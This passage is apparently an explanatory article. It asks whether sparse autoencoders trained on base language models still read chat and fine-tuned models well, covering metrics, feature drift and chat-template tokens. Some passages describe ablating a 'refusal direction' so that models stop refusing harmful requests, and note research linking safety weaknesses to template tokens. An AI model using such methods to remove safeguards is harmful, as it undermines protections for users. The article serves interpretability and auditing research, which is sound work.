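# What sparse dictionaries trained on base models miss in chat and fine-tuned models

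## Sparse dictionaries, base models and chat models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to make that activity readable. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few learned directions. Many of these directions match something a person can name, such as Python programming or mathematical notation. The full set of directions is called the SAE's dictionary, and each entry, with its direction and its rule for when it fires, is called a latent.

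Many of the large public dictionaries were trained on base models, which are language models that have only been pre-trained on general text. The later stages of training, together called post-training (fine-tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences, reinforcement learning), turn a base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and answers as an assistant. The public uses chat models, and safety researchers mostly want to inspect these models' refusals and possible misbehaviour, but they often do so with the base model's dictionary. Experiments so far give mixed evidence on how far they can trust the results.

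### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it carries a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, through its layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. "The activation at layer 15" usually means the value of this vector at that layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google DeepMind's open set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. If a chat model is about to refuse a request, these vectors must therefore contain some trace of that.

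The individual numbers in an activation vector mean little by themselves. SAEs rest on the working hypothesis that much of an activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a set far larger than the number of coordinates. The SAE has to learn this set from unlabeled activations.

### How an SAE works

In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-4, an SAE has two steps and one training objective:

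z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation and b is an offset that the SAE learns. Each row of the matrix W_enc acts as a detector for one latent. The row's product with x − b, plus a constant from b_enc, is that latent's score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions, and the remaining scores, z, are the weights used to add them up. The result, x̂, is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Other SAEs differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. Those in Gemma Scope use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

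The loss has no term for meaning. Readable latents are a by-product of the sparsity limit, because an SAE that can use only k terms reconstructs activations better with directions that recur in the data. Learning a direction that hardly varies in the training activations therefore barely lowers the loss, and training may well assign no latent to it.

A toy model with a residual stream of three numbers shows what happens in this case. The first number runs from casual writing (negative) to formal writing (positive), the second measures how much the text is about chemistry, and the third rises when a refusal is coming, so the behaviour's direction is (0, 0, 1). Both offsets are zero. When a user asks the chat model for a poison recipe, the activation is x = (0.6, 3, 2.4).

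Suppose the dictionary has two latents, "formal" at (1, 0, 0) and "chemistry" at (0, 1, 0), with detectors identical to the directions and k = 2. Then z = (0.6, 3) and x̂ = (0.6, 3, 0). The error is (0, 0, 2.4), which contains the entire refusal component. Someone reading the list of active latents would see "formal" weakly active and "chemistry" strongly active, with no sign of the refusal. The error makes up 38% of this token's squared activation length (5.76 out of 15.12), but averaging over many tokens can hide it. If this token is grouped with 99 harmless tokens at (0.6, 3, 0), which the dictionary reproduces perfectly, the error is only 0.6% of the total squared length.

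Now suppose the SAE had been trained on different text and had learned three latents instead: (0.6, 0, 0.8), which fires on rejection letters, (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which fires on people snapping "no way" in dialogue, and (0, 1, 0), which fires on chemistry. Detectors that make each latent fire alone on its own kind of text are (5/6, 0, 5/8), (−5/6, 0, 5/8) and (0, 1, 0). For the poison request they give z = (2, 1, 3), and with k = 3 the reconstruction is exact. There is still no refusal latent. The refusal is split between the rejection-letter latent, with activation 2, and the "no way" latent, with activation 1. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the behaviour's direction (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). With k = 2 the "no way" latent drops out, and the reconstruction becomes (1.2, 3, 1.6). Part of the refusal is now in the reconstruction error, the rest is attributed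 to the rejection-letter latent, and the reconstruction is more formal than the original.

Real dictionaries have far more latents than the activation has coordinates, so adding thousands of latents together, some in negative amounts, could produce almost any direction. An SAE uses only a few latents at a time, all in positive amounts. In practice, a direction is "missing" when no such sum comes close to it, so there is no sharp line between a missing direction and one scattered across many latents.

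### Measuring a reconstruction

L0, one of three measures that recur in the literature, is the average number of latents that fire on a token. TopK fixes L0 in advance, while with JumpReLU it results from training.

Unexplained variance is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation x, and x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than using the mean every time. The value can exceed 1 when a dictionary is applied to activations very different from those it was trained on.

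The remaining measure is how much the error worsens the model's predictions. Researchers replace x with x̂ at one layer, let the later layers run on the replacement, and record how far the cross-entropy loss rises above the model's ordinary loss. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The rise in loss need not track unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable unexplained variance whether they trained SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of a single sub-layer, but the rise in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They suggest that even a small error in the residual stream can do damage, because everything downstream depends on it.

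Many papers convert the loss into a percentage "recovered", where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss after setting the activation to zero. This scale makes SAEs look better than they are. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 1.70 for the intact chat version of Mistral-7B and 10.37 with one layer's activation set to zero. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.57 would still score 90%, although that increase is equivalent to going from a choice among five or six equally likely tokens to a choice among thirteen. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their own largest SAE, which has 16 million latents. It scores 98.2%, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

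All these figures are averages over many tokens, usually ordinary ones. Gemma Scope's standard evaluation uses 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from pre-training text and excludes special tokens such as the start-of-sequence marker. If a behaviour depends on only a few positions, a reconstruction can lose it without changing the average much, as in the toy case.

### Why researchers reuse dictionaries

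Researchers reuse base-model SAEs on chat models because training new ones takes a lot of compute and storage. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. They used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. A developer may fine-tune the same base model many times, and Kissane and colleagues point out that training a new suite of SAEs after every fine-tune may be prohibitive.

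They also tried briefly training a finished base dictionary further on the chat model's activations, which takes less compute. For Mistral-7B, an SAE adapted this way on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million. They did not check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for the Gemma 3 chat models, starting each chat SAE from its base counterpart and training it further on the chat model's own replies.

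Researchers still commonly reuse base-model dictionaries unchanged, though. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released SAEs for seven models, trained on the base version for six of them and on pre-training data for all seven. The team then used the SAEs for steering, toxicity classification and post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained a dictionary on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data and applied it to the post-trained model. The team expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training.

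### Which model, which text

Two choices hide inside the phrase "trained on the base model". An SAE learns from activations, and activations need both a model to produce them and a text to feed in. A base model can read chat transcripts, and a chat model can read web pages. The same two choices return when researchers test the finished dictionary, which gives four settings for a dictionary that comes from a base model and web text:

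| Model supplying the activations | Web text | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The conditions of training | New text, same model |
| Chat model | Same text, new model | New text and new model |

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured unexplained variance for the base model on general text and on conversations, and for the chat model on conversations. This separates the increase caused by changing the text from the further increase caused by changing the model. Kissane and colleagues' main test covers the remaining combination, a chat model reading a general web-and-books corpus without chat formatting.

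The distinction matters most when a dictionary fails. Suppose a dictionary trained on a base model's activations on web text has no latent for refusal. The base model may have no refusal direction, in which case post-training created it, or it may have one that web text activates too rarely for the SAE to learn. Telling these apart requires training a second dictionary with only the model or only the text changed. "Base dictionary" here therefore means any dictionary trained on a base model's activations, whatever the text, while "webtext dictionary" and "chat-data dictionary" specify only the text.

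### Finding a direction and steering with it

To ask whether a dictionary contains a behaviour, one needs the behaviour's direction from some independent source. The usual method is the difference in means. Researchers run the chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set at a fixed position, and subtract:

r = mean(x on harmful requests) − mean(x on harmless requests)

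In the toy model, means of (0.6, 3, 2.4) and (0.6, 3, 0) give r = (0, 0, 2.4). Chemistry cancels because both sets contain equal amounts of it. With real prompts, the cancelling is only approximate. Galichin and colleagues take the activation at the last of the template tokens, the special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Applying the same subtraction to z instead of x ranks the latents by how much more they fire on harmful requests.

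A difference in averages shows only a correlation. Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's output. The experimenter replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is a direction and α a strength, and observes how the output changes. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. For a latent, d is its column of W_dec. Too large an α makes the text incoherent, so Wang and colleagues chose the strength for each latent such that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. A related operation, ablation, removes an activation's component along a direction r, replacing the activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one.

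*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied both tests to r. Ablating r at every layer and token largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made chat models refuse harmless ones. Later work calls r the refusal direction, but a single direction probably oversimplifies refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven sets of refusals and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or vague requests. Steering along the different directions still has much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a core of latents shared by all the kinds of refusal. This makes r a usable benchmark for a dictionary, but a close match to r would not account for everything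 a model does when it refuses.

### Four ways to fail

A reused dictionary may lack the direction for a behaviour. What drives the behaviour is then in the reconstruction error, as with the toy model's first dictionary, and reading the latents won't reveal it. Post-training may not be the cause. Lieberum and colleagues list as a known problem that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, so a gap in a small dictionary is weak evidence about the model. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction tests whether the behaviour survives. If the direction is absent, the remedy is to train the old dictionary further or to train a crosscoder, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes as a dictionary shared by the base and fine-tuned models.

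The behaviour may also be present but spread over many latents, none of which represents it alone. Reconstruction can then be excellent even though a search for "the refusal latent" finds nothing. An auditor needs to know how many latents it takes to rebuild the direction, and to what cosine similarity. Two latents, as in the toy example, are manageable, but if it takes several dozen, the dictionary is much less useful for that behaviour.

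A base dictionary may also contain a latent that matters in the chat model but has a misleading label. To label a latent, a person or a second language model summarises what the passages on which it fires most strongly have in common. For a base dictionary, those passages are often pre-training text. A latent that helps a chat model refuse a request for a poison recipe could therefore be labelled "rejection letters", which would be a fair summary of the passages but would give no hint of the latent's role in refusal. Labels can mislead even when the model hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scores highly on a common automatic test.

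Finally, the latent can exist and have a reasonable label, but fire on inputs that didn't activate it before. On the poison request, the rejection-letter latent stays at zero in the base model but fires in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and they hypothesize that post-training works largely in this way and adds few new directions. Drift makes firing statistics from the base model out of date, but the old dictionary can still reveal the change if one runs it on both models and compares the results. Wang and colleagues found the latents behind emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow from training on narrowly bad examples, by making this comparison before and after fine-tuning. When a latent fires on new inputs, its old label will often no longer fit either. Relabeling it requires new examples from the chat model, whereas detecting drift requires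 comparing the two models on the same prompts.

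## How well base dictionaries reconstruct chat-model activations

Much of the case for reusing base dictionaries goes back to an interim report that Kissane and colleagues posted in July 2024. The report covers only small models and tests one layer in each, but its appendix has enough figures to check its title's claim that SAEs "(usually)" transfer.

The team trained one SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer of each of six models, the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They used text from the Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, papers and code, for all six SAEs, so the two SAEs in a pair differ only in which model produced the activations. They then spliced each SAE into both models of its pair and measured how well it reconstructed their activations on more text from the Pile.

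### Loss and variance disagree

The table gives the results for the three chat models. "Variance explained" is 100% minus the unexplained variance.

| Chat model | Dictionary | Active latents (L0) | Loss added | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | its own | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | base | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | its own | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
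| Gemma v1 2B | its own | 60 | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 219 | 6.99 | −1499% |

In Mistral's chat model, the base dictionary adds 0.10 to the loss and the chat model's own dictionary adds 0.08, so by that measure the choice of dictionary barely matters. The gap in unexplained variance is larger, with 39.1% for the base dictionary and 30.8% for the chat dictionary. Switching to the base dictionary therefore increases this error by about a quarter, even though more of its latents are active on the average token.

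The report's headline figure is the percentage of loss recovered, and there the difference nearly disappears. With the base dictionary spliced in, the loss is 1.80, against 1.70 for the intact model and 10.37 with the layer zeroed:

(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85%

The chat dictionary scores 99.01%. The two scores are close because the formula has a large denominator. Zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10.37, which is ln 32,000, the loss of a model that gives each of Mistral's 32,000 tokens the same probability. Kissane and colleagues call this baseline very unrealistic. With a denominator this large, an extra 0.02 of loss lowers the score by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The formula doesn't include variance, so the score can't reflect the eight points of variance that the base dictionary loses.

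On Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary explains far less variance than the chat model's own dictionary (59.2% against 76.1%) but adds only about half as much loss. One possible explanation is that the chat model predicts the Pile worse than the base model does, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29 without a dictionary inserted. The base dictionary can only use directions it learned from the base model, so its reconstruction may make the chat model behave more like the base model, which would improve its predictions on web text. Kissane and colleagues didn't test this. If this explanation is right, the added loss on web text can be low partly because the reconstruction removes changes made by post-training, which are what an auditor wants to see.

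Transfer from chat to base was weaker. Mistral's chat dictionary explains only 52.6% of the variance in the base model's activations and adds 0.28 to the model's loss, compared with 0.12 for the base dictionary. The team considers its results suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. That seems fair for most of the variance in Mistral and Qwen, but the two streams are clearly not interchangeable.

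### The tokens left out of the scores

All of these figures leave out activations with unusually large norms, meaning vectors much longer than average. For Mistral, the cut-off was about three times the average length. Such outliers are rare and appear in predictable places:

| Model | Share of tokens | Where the outliers fall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, base | 0.05% | all on the beginning-of-sequence token |
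| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 0.17% | 29% beginning-of-sequence, 71% elsewhere in the first ten positions |
| Gemma v1 2B, base and chat | 0.19% | all on the beginning-of-sequence token |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.19% | 63% beginning-of-sequence, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.22% | 53% beginning-of-sequence, 46% newlines |

Kissane and colleagues excluded outlier activations because a dictionary trained on one model reconstructs the other model's outliers very poorly. Including them raises the base dictionary's mean squared error on Mistral's chat model from 1,327 to 724,350, with about one token in 450 accounting for 99.8% of the total error. The chat model's own dictionary does not have this problem, so an SAE can learn to reconstruct these activations if its training data includes them.

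The effect on the loss varies by model. In Mistral's chat model, the loss added by the base dictionary rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. In Qwen's, it rises from 0.24 to 0.70, well above the 0.43 added by the chat model's own dictionary. Every later token can attend to the first token, so an error there can spread to all the others.

Later projects make similar exclusions. *Qwen-Scope* removed activations with extremely large norms during SAE training, and found them most often on the first token of a sequence in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. McDougall and colleagues masked the padding, start and end tokens when they computed their scores. These exclusions make sense for web text, where such tokens carry little content, but chat prompts also contain template tokens, and a good average score is weak evidence that those are reconstructed well.

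### Repairing a base dictionary

Kissane and colleagues briefly trained the base dictionary further to handle these outliers, so this time they left them in. For Mistral, they trained on 5 million tokens from the Pile. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty and did not tune the procedure.

The adapted dictionary adds 0.11 to the loss and explains 65.4% of the variance, compared with 0.08 and 69.4% for the chat model's own dictionary on the same tokens. It uses 86 latents instead of 101, and its squared error is 1,189, down from 724,350.

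Most of that drop comes from the outliers. On ordinary tokens, the unadapted base dictionary already had an error of 1,327, compared with 1,054 for the chat dictionary. The short training run fixed the outliers and closed about half of the remaining gap, bringing the error to 1,189. For Qwen, training on 2.5 million tokens was enough to bring the variance explained to 74.2%, two points below the chat model's own dictionary.

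McDougall and colleagues cite the 2024 report as a reason for starting their Gemma 3 chat dictionaries from base ones. They say this kind of transfer preserves both reconstruction quality and the interpretability of the latents. The report supports only the claim about reconstruction, since it includes no test of interpretability. A latent can keep its place in the dictionary while its direction shifts during the extra training, so its old label may no longer fit.

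### The Gemma v1 failure

With Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed even without the outliers. The base dictionary raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Its squared error was about sixteen times the variance of the activations, so using the average activation every time would have been far more accurate. Transfer in the other direction was even worse: in the base model, the chat dictionary had 6,928 of its 32,768 latents active on the average token, and the loss reached 98.30.

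Tom Lieberum, who also led the work on Gemma Scope, compared the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions and found them unusually far apart for a model and its fine-tune. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to this difference. Their explanation fits the results, but it rests on a handful of model pairs and doesn't show which weights matter. They did not try their repair on Gemma, so it is unclear whether brief training can fix a dictionary after a failure this large.

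The problem does not extend to the next generation of Gemma. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used a base dictionary on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B because Gemma Scope had no chat dictionaries for that size. Over 409,000 tokens of web text, the added loss was 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. They conclude that the dictionary transfers, and it does work almost as well in the chat model as in the base model, but it performs poorly in both. An extra 0.86 of loss is equivalent to choosing among 2.4 times as many equally likely next tokens.

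In their main experiment, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the chat model. They picked base latents that fire on biology text and forced them to a negative value whenever they fired. The model then answered fewer biology questions correctly. When they kept the same triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents, much of the effect disappeared and the damage to ordinary text grew. So, at least for biology, the base dictionary's directions still mean something specific in the chat model, which a reconstruction score could not have shown.

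### Conversations are harder than web text

Auditors care about chat models in conversation, so Kissane and colleagues also ran a small test with about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The chat models answered each instruction by always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then scored the dictionaries separately on the instructions and the answers, again excluding outliers.

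On Mistral's answers, the base dictionary adds 0.33 to the loss and the chat dictionary adds 0.30, three to four times as much as on the Pile. Without a dictionary, the model's loss on its own answers is only 0.16, equivalent to a typical probability of 85% for the token it chose. That probability falls to 61% with the base dictionary spliced in and 63% with the chat dictionary. The base dictionary still recovers 97.42% of the loss.

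The variance explained falls too, and the pattern suggests a cause:

| Mistral-7B chat model reading | Its own dictionary | Base dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Its own answers | 54.4% | 49.7% |

The chat model's own dictionary scores nearly 15 points lower on answers than on the Pile. Replacing it with the base dictionary lowers the score by about 8 points on the Pile and 5 on answers. For this pair, the text made more difference than which model the dictionary was trained on. This result comes from about 50 prompts, and Galichin and colleagues later separated the two effects across six models. But if the pattern holds, training a new dictionary on the chat model won't help much unless the training text changes too.

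Recent projects have trained SAEs for chat models on different kinds of text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that these are closer to what people deploy. The training text is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages rather than conversations. McDougall and colleagues also used a chat model, but trained on replies to real user prompts from two public datasets.

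The two large recent suites add little new evidence on whether base dictionaries work unmodified in chat models. McDougall and colleagues report no scores for a base dictionary spliced into a chat model in their evaluation section. *Qwen-Scope* reports that a few latents, read from base-model activations, can identify toxic English text without further training, with an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Because the test used the base model, this result isn't evidence about chat models.

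### Fine-tuning on mathematics and code

Later in 2024, participants in an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact tested base dictionaries on two models fine-tuned for narrower purposes. One was MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and the other was Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code.

The results split as before. In the mathematics model, the base dictionary added 0.16 to the loss and explained 58% of the variance. In the code model, it added 4.21, compared with 0.51 in the original base model, and its squared error was more than eleven times the variance. The code model descends from Gemma's chat version, where Kissane and colleagues had already seen transfer fail, so the Python training may not be the cause.

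The course participants also sampled up to 1,000 latents from each dictionary and measured the correlation between how strongly each one fired on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents still had correlations above 0.8, so some may remain usable even when the dictionary as a whole no longer reconstructs anything, though the participants warn that this could be noise.

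They also found that 48% of the dictionary's latents never fired on the test text in base Gemma, but almost all of them fired in the code model. Nearly 8,000 latents had become active, though a sample of 100 fired only weakly. Fine-tuning had probably moved the activations away from what the dictionary was built for, causing latents to fire on the mismatch. Counting newly active latents could therefore overstate the number of new behaviours.

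As a quick check before reusing a dictionary, the participants suggest comparing the two models' activations on the same text. The average cosine similarity was close to 1 for the Mistral pair and 0.66 for the Gemma pair. This is a rule of thumb at best, because it rests on only two pairs. The participants ran every test on general web text, not on mathematics or Python, so even the good Mistral result is weak evidence of how well the dictionary captures what the fine-tuning taught.

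### The deepest layer

Kissane and colleagues looked only at middle layers, and the course participants at earlier ones, so neither group would have detected a failure confined to the last layers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, tested six depths in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several passes. The team trained matching SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B and spliced both sets into the instruction-tuned version.

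At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base dictionary raised the loss about as much as the tuned model's own dictionary did, both on masked general text and on the model's replies to instructions. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss more, and the gap was much larger on the replies than on the general text. The team concludes that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the tuned model needs to follow instructions.

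That is plausible, because the last layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of token, so any change in how the model answers has to appear by then. But a gap in loss alone does not prove that the dictionary is missing directions. Post-training could also cause the gap by making existing directions much stronger, so that the old dictionary reconstructs them at the wrong size.

The good results at shallow layers also need some caution. In Dream-7B, splicing an SAE into an early layer can even lower the loss, so loss is a weak test of what the reconstruction has dropped. The same two dictionaries, when spliced into the base model, differed visibly in variance explained at layer 1 but hardly at all in loss. This experiment doesn't show whether left-to-right chat models also fail at the deepest layer.

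### What an average can hide

A bad average score is enough to rule out reading latents with a dictionary, as with the base dictionary on Gemma v1's chat model. A good average shows that, at the layer tested, the reconstruction keeps most of what the model uses to predict that kind of text. However, as in the toy model, a behaviour that depends on a few tokens barely affects the average.

Suppose that a chat model's refusals depend on the first token of the reply, that one in 500 tokens of the test text is such a token, and that a dictionary misses the refusal completely, so that the probability of the refusing token drops from 90% to 0.6%. The loss on that token rises by 5, and the average loss rises by 5/500, or 0.01. Mistral's 98.85% would become 98.73%. On the Pile, which has no chat turns, the score would not change.

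Kissane and colleagues listed as a next step finding out what makes chat models refuse when base models do not, if their residual streams are so similar. Answering this requires evaluating the dictionary at the tokens where the two models behave differently.

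## Chat-template tokens

Template tokens are the obvious place to look for such a difference, because they appear in every conversation with a chat model and almost never in web text. A chat model also starts its answer from the last template token.

### What a template looks like

Before a message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a fixed pattern of tokens. For one question and one answer, Gemma 2's pattern, which Minder and colleagues reproduce, looks like this:

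| Place in the conversation | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Very start | beginning-of-sequence marker | 1 |
| Before the user's message | marker that opens a turn, the word "user", newline | 3 |
| Between message and reply | marker that closes a turn, newline, marker that opens a turn, the word "model", newline | 5 |
| After the reply | marker that closes a turn, newline | 2 |

That makes ten template tokens, not counting the beginning-of-sequence marker, which often has an outlier activation. "User", "model" and the newlines are ordinary tokens that occur in all kinds of text. The markers that open and close a turn are special tokens, which developers add to the vocabulary for this purpose.

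A base model has had little chance to learn what chat-template tokens mean, because web pages and books don't contain them. The gap between base and chat models is smaller when developers mix formatted conversations into pre-training, but it seems to be large in Llama 3. Minder and colleagues found that some of Llama's template tokens, unlike Gemma's, have very different embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as input to the first layer), apparently between the base and chat versions. Before training crosscoders on the Llama models, they replaced these tokens with stand-ins such as "####".

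An SAE trained on web text has the same gap, whichever model produced the activations, because its training data contains no turn markers.

### Why chat models might use these positions

In a language model that writes from left to right, the activation at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the model can't take the whole request into account in the middle of a user's message. It can first do so at the five template tokens between the message and the reply. At the last of these, the newline after "model", it predicts the first word of the reply.

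These five tokens are also the same in every conversation, so their activations can differ between conversations only because of what came before. Post-training rewards good replies, and a model can improve its replies by summarising the request at these positions, where all later tokens can attend to the summary. A judgement such as "this request is harmful" could well be represented there.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, hypothesise that chat models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region when they decide whether a request is safe, and that this helps to explain why fairly simple attacks can get past their training. They recommend that developers look for safety training that depends less on template tokens. Concentrating this information in a few tokens narrows down where someone reading a model's latents needs to look,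 but a dictionary that fails at those tokens could miss much of the model's safety behaviour.

### Patching the template tokens

Minder and colleagues tested how much of a chat model's behaviour depends on its activations at template tokens. They ran the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same 512 conversations, with replies written by the chat model. At layer 13 of 26, they combined the chat model's activations at the template tokens with the base model's activations at all other tokens, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result.

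To score the result, the team measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the unaltered chat model. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The team left out the first token of each reply to keep the comparison fair, because the model predicts that token from the last template token, where the hybrid already has the chat model's own activation.

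The baseline is a run in which every token keeps its base activation. Minder and colleagues describe 0.482 and 1.69 as the divergence "between base and chat models", and the context suggests these are the baseline values.

| Part of the reply | No patch | Template tokens patched | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.482 | 0.239 | 50% |
| Tokens 2 to 10 | 1.69 | 0.507 | 70% |

Correcting a few positions therefore removes half of the divergence over the whole reply and 70% of it over the first nine measured tokens. The early tokens matter most for refusal, since a chat model usually starts to refuse or comply within a few words. The hybrid keeps base activations at all the reply's ordinary tokens, so the later layers must get much of the information they need from the template positions through attention. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on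 700,000 tokens of public chat logs, with replies that Gemma had not written. The pattern also fits their finding that 40% of the chat-only latents in their crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens.

But the patch includes template tokens from before the user's message. Their activations can't contain anything about the request, but they may signal to later layers that the text is a conversation, and some of the improvement may come from that alone. Copying template activations from one request to another would separate this effect from that of request-specific information. If the model then answered the wrong request, or refused a harmless one, the request-specific information would be responsible for the improvement. The experiment also covers only a middle layer of a small model.

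The patch uses real activations and no dictionary. It shows that the base and chat models differ at template tokens in ways that affect the reply, but a base dictionary could still have the directions needed to represent that difference.

### Training dictionaries on template tokens

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured SAE errors at special tokens separately in *Breaking the Block*. They trained SAEs on activations from seven Llama and Qwen chat models, using about 41 million tokens per SAE, and compared three ways of supplying the text.

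The team trained one set of SAEs on text from the Pile, joined and cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens. They trained a second set on conversations in the chat template, joined and cut in the same way. For the third set, they fed the model one conversation at a time, a method they call FAST. They then tested all the SAEs on 5,000 other conversations.

The table shows mean squared errors for two of the models at layer 18, converted from the base-2 logarithms that Li and colleagues report. The scale differs between models, so figures can be compared only within the same model.

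| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B, all tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, special tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, all tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, in blocks | 4.01 | 36.7 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Conversations, in blocks | 2.78 | 2.85 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Conversations, one at a time | 2.62 | 1.57 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

For Qwen, the Pile dictionary's error is about nine times as large at special tokens as over all tokens. Training on single conversations instead of the Pile reduces the overall error by a third and the special-token error by a factor of 23. The problem is milder in Llama, where the Pile dictionary's error at special tokens is twice its overall error, and training on single conversations reduces the special-token error by a factor of about three. At layer 4 of the smallest Llama model, the three methods are practically tied.

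Training on chat data alone doesn't always fix a dictionary's error on special tokens. At layer 4 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, that error is 14.1 for the dictionary trained on the Pile and still 9.7 for the one trained on blocks of conversations. Feeding in one conversation at a time lowers it to 0.23.

Li and colleagues blame joining unrelated texts into blocks. Tokens can then attend to the conversation before their own, which makes the activations noisier. To test this, they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation, and the gradients became noisier early in training. They also ruled out context length as the cause. For one Llama model, FAST worked almost as well when they cut conversations off at 2,048 tokens, the block length.

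Position may also explain some of the difference. A conversation fed in alone starts at the first position, where Qwen models tend to have outlier activations. In a block, most conversations start partway through, so the SAE is rarely trained on a template token at the first position. If the test conversations were also fed in one at a time and the special-token score includes the opening marker, that one token could account for much of the error. The experiment with unrelated text doesn't settle this, because the added text also moves the conversation away from the first position. The opening marker can't contain information about the request that follows it, so a large error there is less worrying for an auditor than a smaller one just before the reply.

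The team also steered a model with latents related to special tokens, using 1,010 instructions. Moderate steering made the answers more engaging and relevant, while strong steering made them repetitive. This is further evidence that activity at these tokens affects the reply, but it doesn't show that steering with these latents can control a particular behaviour such as refusal.

Leaving out the template may also affect crosscoders. Minder and colleagues examined a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two Gemma models without the chat template. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) looked exclusive to the chat model, compared with 3,176 of 73,728 (4.3%) in a similar but larger crosscoder trained with the template. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons. The comparison is weak because many of the latents in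 both counts look exclusive only as a side effect of the training method.

### How averaging hides the problem

Template tokens are few enough for an average to hide errors there, just as it hid the missed refusal in the toy model. Take a hypothetical conversation of 200 tokens, ten of which are template tokens. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.20 at the 190 ordinary tokens and 0.60 at the template tokens, and that activations vary equally at both. The average is then

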